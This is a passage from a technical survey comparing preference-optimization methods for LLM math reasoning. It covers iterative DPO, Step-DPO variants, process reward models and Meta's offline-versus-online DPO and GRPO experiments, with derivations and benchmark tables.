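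*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation. This Meta study, which included three of the researchers behind Iterative RPO, found that the NLL term did not improve DPO on mathematics problems when the model's samples were regularly renewed. The chosen solutions had lost little probability to begin with, so the term had little to correct. The researchers also noticed that dividing the term by length can favour short solutions, because a 50-token solution gets twice as strong a push on its log-probability as a 100-token one.

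This account fits the other experiments better. Xiong and colleagues saw DPO destroy Gemma's reasoning within a few steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but not at $4 \times 10^{-7}$. They also kept each round short, usually finding the best model after 150 to 600 steps of 32 pairs, or at most about 19,000 pairs. Pang and colleagues used a learning rate of $7 \times 10^{-7}$ and allowed up to 5,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 80,000 pairs. The longer a model trains on samples from an old version of itself, the further the probability of the chosen solutions can fall. If this account is right, the NLL term is most useful as a safeguard for long rounds and high learning rates, and as a replacement for SFT when the model has had none. No one has tested this directly by varying the length of the rounds with and without the term.

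### Iterative DPO on recent models

Since 2025, most tests of iterative DPO in mathematics have used Qwen models. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes six rounds of training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 8,000 MATH problems, which raised the model's average score from 32.0% to 48.2%, close to models trained with reinforcement learning. Progress almost stopped after three rounds, so Tu and colleagues raised the sampling temperature. The same approach achieved little on Llama 3.1 8B. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) reports 47.8% for another version of iterative DPO, trained in two days on a single GPU, and 46.9% for Tu and colleagues' model. The two papers' scores for Tu and colleagues' model differ by 1.3 points, more than the new version's 0.9-point lead over it.

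The most careful comparison is in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025). They tuned every method's settings, averaged scores over 16 answers per problem, and left out AIME because its results were very noisy. All the methods started from the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B model. RAFT++ is RAFT plus two parts of PPO: the correction for slightly outdated samples and the limit on how far one batch can change the model.

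| Method | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.3 | 11.0 | 18.6 | 23.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 76.0 | 31.2 | 39.3 | 48.8 |
| RAFT | 77.4 | 40.8 | 38.6 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 79.0 | 39.3 | 39.1 | 52.5 |
| RAFT++ | 80.2 | 44.9 | 43.3 | 56.1 |
| GRPO | 81.3 | 45.5 | 42.2 | 56.3 |

Iterative DPO doubled the average score but still scored lowest among the trained models. It scored below RAFT, which does not train on wrong solutions, although nearly all of that gap comes from Minerva Math. Xiong, Shi and colleagues found the opposite order on four models in 2024.

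The comparison may disadvantage the DPO loss, because the researchers ran iterative DPO with Zhang and colleagues' code, which trains in several separate rounds, while RAFT drew new samples after every 1,024 problems. In Zhang and colleagues' own results on the same three benchmarks, iterative DPO averaged 48.5% and RAFT 48.9%. Iterative DPO scored about the same in both projects, but RAFT scored more than 3 points higher in the newer one, possibly because it sampled more often.

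Running SFT first also made a large difference. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, which included AIME and AMC, iterative DPO from the base model averaged 47.0% and PPO 51.8%. After SFT, which alone brought the model to 44.4%, iterative DPO also reached 51.8%.

A base model's gains are a poor measure of how much mathematics it learned. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B before further training, Xiong, Yao and colleagues measured 41.3% on MATH-500, while the project's model card, RLHFlow's *Qwen2.5-7B-DPO*, lists 52.4% and its code page lists 65.4%. This 24-point difference must come from the prompt, the sampling or the grading, and training can recover much of it by teaching the model to present its answers properly. There is less to recover in a model that has already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Rao and colleagues started from such a model, Qwen3-4B, and raised its average from 55.2% to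 56.7% using iterative DPO with two samples per problem.

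## Step-DPO: preferences over single reasoning steps

Iterative training supplies new preference pairs, but whole-solution DPO still penalizes the correct steps in a wrong solution, as with the failed trigonometry solution described earlier. In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) argued that this is why DPO had done little for mathematics, where the first error often comes midway through a solution. Their method applies the DPO loss to one step at a time.

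### The credit problem

The log-probability of a solution with steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is the sum of the steps' log-probabilities, and DPO multiplies every step's gradient by the same factor, $\beta\sigma(-m)$. Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each step contributed to the result.

In this example, a model must find the price of a 40-dollar coat after it falls by 25% and then rises by 10%. The correct answer is 33 dollars, but the model calculates the 10% rise from the original price and gets 34. The table shows which texts each method makes more or less probable.

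| Text | Correct? | Whole-solution DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution, step 1: 25% of 40 is 10. | Yes | Down | No push (part of the prompt) |
| Wrong solution, step 2: 40 − 10 = 30. | Yes | Down | No push (part of the prompt) |
| Wrong solution, step 3: 10% of 40 is 4. | No | Down | Down |
| Wrong solution, step 4: 30 + 4 = 34. | Builds on the error | Down | Not used |
| Separate correct solution: 40 × 0.75 = 30, and 30 × 1.1 = 33. | Yes | Up | Not used |
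| New step 3, sampled after steps 1 and 2: 10% of 30 is 3. | Yes | Not used | Up |

Over many pairs, the problem is smaller than this one pair suggests. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and writes both solutions in every pair itself. Since $p$ is the total probability of all correct solutions, the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is $\nabla p / p$ over correct solutions and $-\nabla p/(1-p)$ over wrong ones. At the start of training, when all pairs have the same weight, the average DPO step is therefore in the direction

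$$\frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)},$$

which is the direction that raises accuracy on the problem fastest. A step that makes success more likely turns up more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones, so the upward pushes on it outweigh the downward ones. But a real dataset has only a few pairs per problem, and training often goes over the same pairs several times, so the pushes may not balance. Step-level methods try to remove this noise.

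### How Step-DPO builds its pairs

Lai and colleagues' procedure has three stages:

1. The model solves problems in numbered steps, and the dataset builder keeps the solutions with a wrong final answer.
2. GPT-4 or a person checks the steps in order until the first error, at step $k$. This step, $s_l$, is the rejected one.
3. The model receives the problem and the correct steps before step $k$ ($s_{<k}$), and writes several continuations. The builder keeps those that reach the right answer and takes the first step of one of them as the chosen step, $s_w$. GPT-4 or a person can discard it if it is wrong in spite of the right final answer.

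The loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}\right).$$

Step-DPO uses the ordinary DPO loss with a longer prompt, so standard DPO code can train on the pairs. Both texts stop after one step, so they also contain little of the repeated text that causes problems in near-identical pairs.

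In one pair from the dataset, the model has to reduce −2505 modulo 12 after three correct steps. The rejected step adds 12 × 210 and gets 30 instead of 15. The chosen step divides by 12, finds a remainder of −9 and adds 12 to get 3. The rejected step uses a valid method and makes only an arithmetic error, so even a loss applied to a single step lowers the probability of some correct text.

### The results in 2024

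Lai and colleagues built about 10,000 pairs, mostly from variants of GSM8K and MATH problems. They first fine-tuned several open models on 299,000 worked solutions, then trained them with Step-DPO. They also applied Step-DPO to two models already trained with reinforcement learning, DeepSeekMath-RL and Qwen2-72B-Instruct.

| Starting model | MATH before | MATH after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
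|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B, SFT | 52.9 | 54.1 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2 7B, SFT | 54.8 | 55.8 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Qwen1.5 32B, SFT | 54.9 | 56.9 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2 57B, SFT | 54.6 | 56.5 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, SFT | 56.9 | 59.5 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2 72B, SFT | 61.7 | 64.7 | 92.9 | 93.9 |
| DeepSeekMath-RL 7B | 51.7 | 53.2 | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 69.4 | 70.8 | 92.4 | 94.0 |

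The comparison with plain DPO used 5,000 pairs and covered only MATH. On the 7B Qwen2 model, DPO raised accuracy from 54.8% to 55.0% and Step-DPO to 55.8%. On the 72B model, DPO raised it from 61.7% to 62.5% and Step-DPO to 64.1%. The 0.8-point gap between the two methods on the small model could be chance, but the 1.6-point gap on the large one is more convincing.

The source of the chosen step made a similar difference. When GPT-4 wrote the corrections, the 7B model reached only 55.1%. Lai and colleagues explain that the model assigns GPT-4's wording a much lower probability than its own, and that this probability is hard to raise.

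### Three variants

Step-DPO needs a judge to find the error. *Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by generating errors after a known step. It cuts off a correct solution after a random step and lets the model continue at a raised temperature until it reaches a wrong answer. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4, because an abrupt jump produced garbled text. The shared opening serves as the prompt, the original ending as the chosen text, and the faulty ending as the rejected text. The error can lie anywhere after the cut, so the label is less exact than in Step-DPO. Training mixes these pairs with ordinary DPO pairs.

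Lu and colleagues' method assumes that a solution with the right answer has correct steps. They checked 87 such solutions and found errors in only 2 of 369 steps. These solutions were far better than the olympiad solutions that Guo and colleagues graded, but they were for GSM8K and MATH problems, and Lu and colleagues had already removed solutions containing words such as "error" or "apologies".

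Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that Step-DPO discards every step except one. They keep whole solutions and give each step its own weight in the gradient. A process reward model, which is a network that scores individual steps, gives step $i$ a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1. The weights are

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} \;\text{ (chosen)}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}} \;\text{ (rejected)},$$

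so training raises the best steps of the chosen solution most and lowers the worst steps of the rejected one most. With their setting of $\gamma = 0.5$, the weighting is mild. If the scorer gave the coat solution's two correct steps 0.9 and its last two steps 0.1, the correct steps would each get 20% of the downward push and the others 30%. The weights also add up to one, so a solution with many steps no longer gets a larger total push than a solution with few. Some of the method's effect may come from this normalisation instead of from the step scores.

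*MDPO* (Lin, 2025) combines three kinds of preference pairs, 30,000 in all. The first kind compares whole solutions. For the second, the model writes several continuations from each point in a wrong solution, and Lin marks a step as unreliable if the share of wrong answers is higher after it than before it. With few samples, chance alone will often raise that share. For the third kind, GPT-4 finds and corrects the first calculation error. Lin also replaces the DPO loss with that of SimPO, which uses the average log-probability per token and no reference model.

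The methods differ in who or what finds the error, and at what cost:

| Method | Source of the step label | Main cost | Text in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | GPT-4 or a person | A step-by-step check of each wrong solution | One step on each side |
| Step-Controlled DPO | Final answers of new continuations | Extra sampling | Everything after the cut |
| Full-Step-DPO | A scorer trained on final answers | 8.5 GPU-hours for the scorer's data, plus its training | Every step, weighted |
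| MDPO | Error rates of continuations, and GPT-4 for calculations | Sampling from every step, plus GPT-4 | Whole solutions and endings |

### The variants on shared models

Each cell in the next table gives accuracy on GSM8K, then on MATH. The DPO run in the first row used about as many pairs as Step-Controlled DPO.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 / 28.2 | 81.4 / 29.0 | – | Step-Controlled: 81.7 / 29.3 |
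| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 / 28.2 | 70.7 / 24.8 | 79.6 / 28.9 | Full-Step: 81.4 / 30.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 78.5 / 32.6 | 62.3 / 23.4 | 80.1 / 31.8 | Full-Step: 82.0 / 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, SFT | 86.4 / 51.7 | 87.3 / 51.7 | 86.6 / 52.9 | Full-Step: 87.9 / 53.2 |
| Qwen2 7B, SFT | 88.3 / 53.9 | 27.3 / 20.0 | 88.4 / 54.9 | Full-Step: 89.3 / 55.4 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 81.7 / 54.2 | 81.9 / 54.6 | 82.1 / 55.1 | MDPO: 83.4 / 56.5 |

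The largest differences are between runs of plain DPO. The experiments in the first two rows start from the same model, but DPO raised the GSM8K score by 3.7 points in one and lowered it by 7 in the other. On the fine-tuned Qwen2 model, Lai and colleagues measured 55.0% on MATH after DPO, while Xu, Mao and colleagues measured 20.0%.

The settings probably explain much of this. On MetaMath-Mistral, Lu and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.5 and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$. Xu, Mao and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05 and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, with 16 pairs per problem. The lower $\beta$ and higher learning rate let the model drift much further from its starting point. So Full-Step-DPO's advantage over DPO in Xu, Mao and colleagues' experiment mostly reflects how badly that DPO run failed. With Lu and colleagues' settings, plain DPO matched Full-Step-DPO's GSM8K score on the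 same model but scored 1.5 points lower on MATH.

Lu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing Step-Controlled DPO against DPO with an equal amount of data. Step-Controlled DPO scored higher on both GSM8K and MATH for all four models they trained. The gains were 0.3 points on each test for MetaMath-Mistral, but 1.1 on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH for a Mistral model that solves problems with code. None of the gains is large, but eight in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance.

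MDPO's advantage is harder to trace to step labels. In Lin's ablation on GSM8K, the whole-solution pairs alone raised accuracy from 81.7% to 82.5%, adding the second kind of pair raised it to 83.2%, and adding the calculation pairs raised it to 83.4%. Lin credits the second kind with the largest contribution, but the whole-solution pairs added slightly more, and all these differences are close to the statistical error. The calculation pairs had a clearer effect on GSM-HARD, a version of GSM8K with more difficult numbers. Training on them alone raised accuracy from 42.1% to 45.5%, compared with 42.9% for Step-DPO.

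### A learned scorer returns

DPO was attractive partly because it needed no reward model. Full-Step-DPO trains one again, and Step-DPO relies on GPT-4, which is also a learned judge. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2026 paper, replaces GPT-4 with a process reward model in its version of Step-DPO. Any such judge can be wrong, and a strong model may become better at math than its judge. In Lai and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4-1106 solved 64.3% of MATH problems, fewer than Qwen2-72B-Instruct solved before Step-DPO. However, checking a step is often easier than solving the problem.

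Xu, Mao and colleagues reply that their scorer takes little compute and needs no outside labels. They sample 32 solutions per problem and label every step 1 if its solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong. These labels are crude, but a step that occurs in both kinds of solution gets both labels, so the scorer learns roughly how often such a step leads to a correct solution. When they instead estimated each label from additional continuations, accuracy changed by only about 1 point when the scorer chose among 15 solutions, while the compute required rose steeply.

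Another approach does without a scorer. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) sample continuations from the steps of a wrong solution to look for the "first pit", the first step after which the model can be expected to fail. They cut the rejected solution off there and pair it with a complete correct one. An answer checker supplies all the labels, but the rejected text still contains the correct steps before the pit.

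As Setlur and colleagues added problems, standard DPO stopped improving, while the per-step version matched SFT trained on eight times as much data. By their fitted scaling curves, eight times as much data cuts the error rate by only about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

They also connect the method to reinforcement learning. *GPO* (2025) gives a version of the result for pairs of next steps that share the same opening. If the preferred step is the one with the higher advantage $A$ (how much it raises the expected reward), the optimal model for per-step DPO also maximises

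$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \log \pi(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})\, \exp\!\left(\frac{A(s_i)}{\beta}\right)\right],$$

with solutions sampled from the reference model. This is imitation in which each step counts according to how much it helps. The advantage does the work of the scorer, but someone still has to estimate it, by sampling or with a network.

### Small gains on strong models

Wang and colleagues credit Step-DPO with notable improvements on word problems. Xu, Mao and colleagues tested the two 7B models that Lai and colleagues had released and found gains of about 1 point on MATH and 0.1 to 0.2 points on GSM8K. On two less familiar tests, one of Chinese college-entrance problems and one of undergraduate science problems, Step-DPO lowered the score in five of eight cases. Full-Step-DPO raised it in seven, but the tests have only 385 and 272 problems. Even Full-Step-DPO improved the stronger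 models less, adding 3.7 points on GSM8K to MetaMath-Mistral and 1.0 to the fine-tuned Qwen2.

In Lai and colleagues' experiments, Step-DPO added 3.0 points on MATH to the 72B SFT model and only 1.0 to the 7B one, although the larger model started higher. They suggest that large models have more unused ability left after SFT. The gain was only 1.4 points on Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which had already had more training. Prior training may therefore limit the benefit more than a high starting score does. When accuracy is already high, a small gain can also matter more than it appears to. Qwen2-72B-Instruct's rise from 92.4% to 94.0% on GSM8K removed about a fifth of its errors.

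### When a later step corrects the error

All four methods were developed on models that write fairly short solutions, in which an early mistake usually makes the later steps wrong. Newer reasoning models often go back and correct their mistakes. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that a solution can then be right even though one of its steps is wrong. In a failed solution, the model may have corrected the first error, and a different step may have caused the wrong answer. Step-DPO would train against the corrected step instead of the one that caused the wrong answer. Lu and colleagues' filter removes solutions in which the model apologises for a mistake, so their chosen solutions contain few examples of recovery.

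Step scorers have trouble with solutions that contain an error and then correct it. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested three scorers on solutions that all reached the right answer. The scorers judged 98%, 93% and 79% of the solutions without a wrong step to be correct, but only 88%, 59% and 27% of those with a corrected error.

Labels from sampling fail in the opposite way, because a wrong step looks harmless if the model usually corrects it later. Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Yang and colleagues used about 23,040 GPU-hours to label roughly a million steps with eight continuations each. When they labelled a sample of solutions with two different models, the labels agreed on only 79% of the steps, and agreement was lower in longer solutions.

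Their alternative is to have a reasoning model mark a step wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. A scorer trained on these labels picked a correct solution from 64 candidates for 81.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 77.8% for the best existing scorer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* proposes judging only the reasoning that the model has not retracted. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still uses sampling, but has a language model detect later corrections and change the labels.

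These tests evaluate scorers, and there is little evidence on step-level DPO itself. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes one project that generated long solutions, had a language model score the steps, and trained with a step-wise DPO loss. Setlur and colleagues' criterion would also suit long solutions in principle, since an error that the model reliably corrects is not a pit, but finding the pits takes the same compute-intensive sampling.

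Two studies suggest that early errors still matter. *First Try Matters* (2025) separates the reasoning that leads to a model's first candidate answer from the reflection that follows. It finds that training on solutions with more reflection helps mainly by making the first answer correct more often, not by teaching the model to correct errors. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), errors in the first step substantially worsened the later reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, even though these models can correct themselves. Using a reward model to keep only good first steps reduced the computation needed to generate answers by up to 70% without reducing accuracy.

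## Meta's 2025 comparison of offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta applied the ordinary DPO loss to whole solutions, rather than to individual steps as step-level methods do. They varied how often the model sampled new solutions, from once before training to once before every update. They also trained the same model with GRPO, which had become the usual method for problems with checkable answers.

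### How GRPO scores a group of solutions

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind DeepSeek-R1, introduced GRPO in 2024 as a version of PPO without the critic. For each problem $x$, the model samples a group of $G$ solutions, and the answer checker gives each one a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The advantage of solution $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

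so the group's average reward takes the place of the critic's prediction. Training then maximises

$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right].$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of a token under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The clip function keeps this ratio within a range, usually 0.8 to 1.2, as in PPO. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty.

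The table shows the advantages for groups of eight solutions.

| Group | Each correct solution | Each wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 7 wrong | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 correct, 4 wrong | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 correct, 1 wrong | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 correct | 0 | – |

In GRPO, the rarer result in a group gets the larger advantage in absolute value, and the group's advantages sum to zero. A group with only correct or only wrong solutions has no effect on training, just as it yields no pair for DPO. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so GRPO has the same credit-assignment problem as whole-solution DPO.

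Lanchantin and colleagues used a simpler version that does not divide by the standard deviation or the length of the solution. The advantages in the first row of the table would then be 0.875 and −0.125. They had found the length-normalised loss less stable. They also sampled a new group for every update, so $\rho$ was always 1 and the clipping had no effect.

### From offline to online training

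One copy of the model generates solutions while another learns from them. Every $s$ updates, Lanchantin and colleagues copied the learning model's current parameters into the generating model. Offline training never refreshes the generating model, and online training refreshes it after every update ($s = 1$). The researchers call the settings in between semi-online, and tested intervals of 100 and 10 updates. Iterative RPO also falls in between, but Pang and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 updates per round.

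In semi-online training, the generating model doesn't change between refreshes, so it can produce all the solutions for the next interval in parallel without waiting for each update to finish.

The experiment started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The problems came from NuminaMath, a collection of about 860,000 competition and school problems with answers. Lanchantin and colleagues removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems, which left 261,440, and set aside 1,980 each for validation and testing. For DPO, they paired one random correct solution with one random wrong solution to the same problem. For GRPO, they used groups of eight solutions per problem. They trained both methods with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a batch size of 64, and limited solutions to 2,048 tokens.

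The researchers tested each model by sampling 50 solutions to every problem. The table gives the average accuracy and the standard error they reported.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 ± 1.6 | 33.9 ± 0.6 | 23.7 ± 5.2 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 ± 1.6 | 36.4 ± 0.6 | 28.8 ± 7.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 ± 1.2 | 39.3 ± 0.4 | 35.1 ± 5.3 |
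| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 39.4 ± 0.5 | 31.4 ± 4.3 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 ± 1.2 | 39.6 ± 0.5 | 32.9 ± 5.2 |
| GRPO | 58.1 ± 1.3 | 38.8 ± 0.5 | 33.6 ± 5.1 |

Offline DPO clearly helped, gaining 6.3 points on MATH-500, almost three times the combined error of the two scores. Online DPO added another 5 points on MATH-500, two and a half times the error, and 3.2 points on NuminaMath, four times the error. The last four rows differ by about the size of their errors or less. Refreshing every 10 updates even scored lower on MATH-500 than refreshing every 100, which suggests these differences are noise. The AMC errors are too large to separate any of the methods.

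The reported errors are about as large as the random variation from answering each test problem once. An average over 50 answers should vary much less, so the table probably overstates the sampling error. But the errors do not include variation between training runs, which could easily move a score by a point. The evidence therefore supports a tie between GRPO and frequently refreshed DPO.

### Fresh samples or a fresh reference model

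On the mathematics problems, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model along with the generating model in the semi-online and online runs, but kept the original reference model in the offline run. In the 2024 experiment on Gemma with Python, updating the reference model accounted for more than half of the gain. Some of the 5-point gain from offline to semi-online DPO may therefore come from the weaker overall penalty for moving away from the original model.

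A parallel experiment on chat better separates the effect of fresh samples from that of refreshing the reference model. Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model to label the pairs and never refreshed the reference model. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.3% before training, 53.2% after offline DPO, 81.6% after semi-online DPO, which refreshed the model generating the samples every 10 updates, and 83.1% after online DPO. Fresh samples were enough for a large improvement in chat, though longer answers may have helped, since the reward model favoured them.

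In the chat experiment, online DPO on chat prompts alone, with a reward unrelated to mathematics, lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training that model further on mathematics raised it to 54.7%. Training on mathematics first and chat second left accuracy at 33.3%. When the researchers mixed both kinds of prompt in every batch, the model scored 57.3% on MATH-500, close to the result of training on mathematics alone, and its chat scores also improved.

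The tie between DPO and GRPO conflicts with *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, in which Xiong and colleagues found GRPO well ahead of iterative DPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The samples in their DPO runs may have been too old. The starting models also differed, and Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one. Varying the refresh interval on Qwen could show whether sample age or the starting model mattered.

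### Shrinking answers and falling entropy

Frequent sampling caused some problems. When Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO on mathematics with a fixed reference model, the answers could become extremely short, and validation accuracy fell. Faster training made this more likely. At the start of training, the model's shorter answers were more often correct than its longer ones, so the chosen solution in a pair tended to be the shorter one. The answers also split into a very short group and a very long group, which the researchers suspect contributed to the collapse.

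The DPO loss may be another cause. For solutions sampled from the current model, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is a KL divergence, which is never negative and adds up token by token. Once the model has moved away from a fixed reference, its longer solutions therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards.

Suppose the log-ratio averages 0.02 per token and $\beta$ is 0.1. A 1,000-token solution then has an implicit reward of 2, and a 200-token solution has a reward of 0.4. The pair has a margin of −1.6 and a weight of 0.83 if the short solution is the chosen one, compared with a margin of 1.6 and a weight of 0.17 if the long one is. DPO would then give more weight to pairs in which the shorter solution is chosen. Refreshing the reference model resets the implicit rewards to zero and removes this bias. Lanchantin and colleagues did not test this explanation, but with a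 refreshed reference model, the answers gradually became longer instead.

DPO runs also sometimes diverged suddenly. Increasing epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimiser that damps updates when gradients are small, made this less frequent.

Another side effect, seen with both losses, was a sharp fall in the entropy of the next-token distribution in all the semi-online and online runs on mathematics. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. When it falls, the model's samples become more alike, as they did in the iterative experiments. Offline DPO showed no such fall, but the researchers measured entropy on the sampled solutions. In the offline run these came from the original model, so a fall in the trained model's entropy would not have shown up.

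Meta's researchers added an entropy bonus to the DPO loss at four strengths, but could not keep entropy stable throughout training. Training on wrong solutions as well as correct ones may slow the loss of entropy. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT, which trains only on correct solutions, lost entropy quickly. RAFT improved faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 iterations, but GRPO then overtook it.

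### Using every pair

Ordinary DPO leaves most of a group of solutions unused. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore tried pairing every correct solution with every wrong one and averaging the losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{all\text{-}pairs}} = \frac{1}{k(n-k)}\sum_{i\,\text{correct}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}} -\log\sigma(\hat r_i - \hat r_j),$$

where $k$ of the $n$ solutions are correct. Accuracy on the validation problems was about the same as with one random pair. Adding the GRPO loss to the all-pairs loss made no clear difference either.

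In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) report instead that training on groups of answers beat training on single pairs, both offline and online. Their offline data consisted of general prompts with answers from several models. A reward model ranked the answers, and the best eight counted as good and the worst eight as bad (four of each for the largest model). Online, they sampled solutions to mathematics problems from the current model and judged them with an answer checker. The table shows the average accuracy on mathematics tests. They trained all the models with an NLL term in the loss, which helped in their experiments but not in Meta's.

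| Training | Starting model | One random pair | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Gemma 3 4B, SFT | 21.4 | 22.3 |
| Offline | Olmo 3 7B, SFT | 46.5 | 52.2 |
| Offline | Olmo 3.1 32B, SFT | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Online | Qwen3 4B, base | 45.7 | 46.6 |

The gain was large for the two Olmo models but less than a point in the online run. Leng and colleagues chose which version of each model to report partly by its scores on mathematics tests, which makes the small online difference even less certain. That difference is compatible with Meta's null result.

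They show that a random pair gives the same gradient on average as the full set of pairs, but with more random variation. This variation probably matters less online, because the model keeps generating new pairs. In the offline runs, all-pairs training also used 8 or 16 answers per prompt, while single-pair DPO used two. When Leng and colleagues gave single-pair DPO the best and worst answers instead of a random pair, its gap with all-pairs training narrowed.

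*DGPO* (2026) reports gains from a different groupwise loss, but the researchers trained the model to distinguish solutions by which question they answer, not by whether they are correct. They had a language model write a reversed version of each of 817 mathematics problems, for example by giving the result and asking for one of the original numbers. For each problem, the preferred group contained three solutions to that problem, and the other group contained three solutions to the reversed version.

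DGPO raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on five tests from 22.0% to 24.7%, but 2 of those 2.7 points came from three more correct answers on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. DGPO also adds a small network that estimates whether a solution fits the question. Without this network, the average was 21.8%, slightly below the starting score. Groupwise comparison alone therefore brought no gain, so the result gives little reason to doubt Meta's finding about all-pairs DPO.

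### How close GRPO is to DPO

The similar results have a mathematical explanation. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, showed that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards is a contrast between the correct and the wrong solutions in a group. Let $\hat p$ be the share of correct solutions, and let $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ be the averages of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the correct and the wrong ones. With fresh samples and no division by length, the advantages combine to give the update

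$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\;\big(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\big).$$

DPO on all pairs also raises correct solutions and lowers wrong ones, with a weight of $\beta\sigma(-m)$ on each pair. If the reference model is identical to the current model, every margin is zero and every weight is $\beta/2$. The update is then

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\big).$$

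For a single problem, DPO and GRPO change the model in the same direction. They differ only in how much weight each problem gets. DPO gives equal weight to every problem that has a pair, while GRPO gives a weight of 0.5 to a problem with four correct solutions out of eight and 0.33 to a problem with one. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states as a theorem that, for right-or-wrong rewards and without clipping, both gradients are sums of the same pairwise terms with different positive weights.

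In Meta's online DPO run, the researchers refreshed the reference model after every update, so the margin was always zero when the next update began. The logistic curve in the DPO loss therefore had no effect, and $\beta$ only scaled the gradient. Online DPO was in effect a policy-gradient method with one correct and one wrong solution per problem, so mathematically, one would expect it to tie with GRPO.

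Wu and colleagues also tested the idea by running GRPO with groups of only two solutions. If one solution is correct and the other wrong, their advantages are 1 and −1. Each score in the table is the average accuracy over MATH-500, AMC 2023, Minerva Math, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench after training on MATH.

| Starting model | Before | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Hours, groups of 2 | Hours, groups of 16 |
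|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 |

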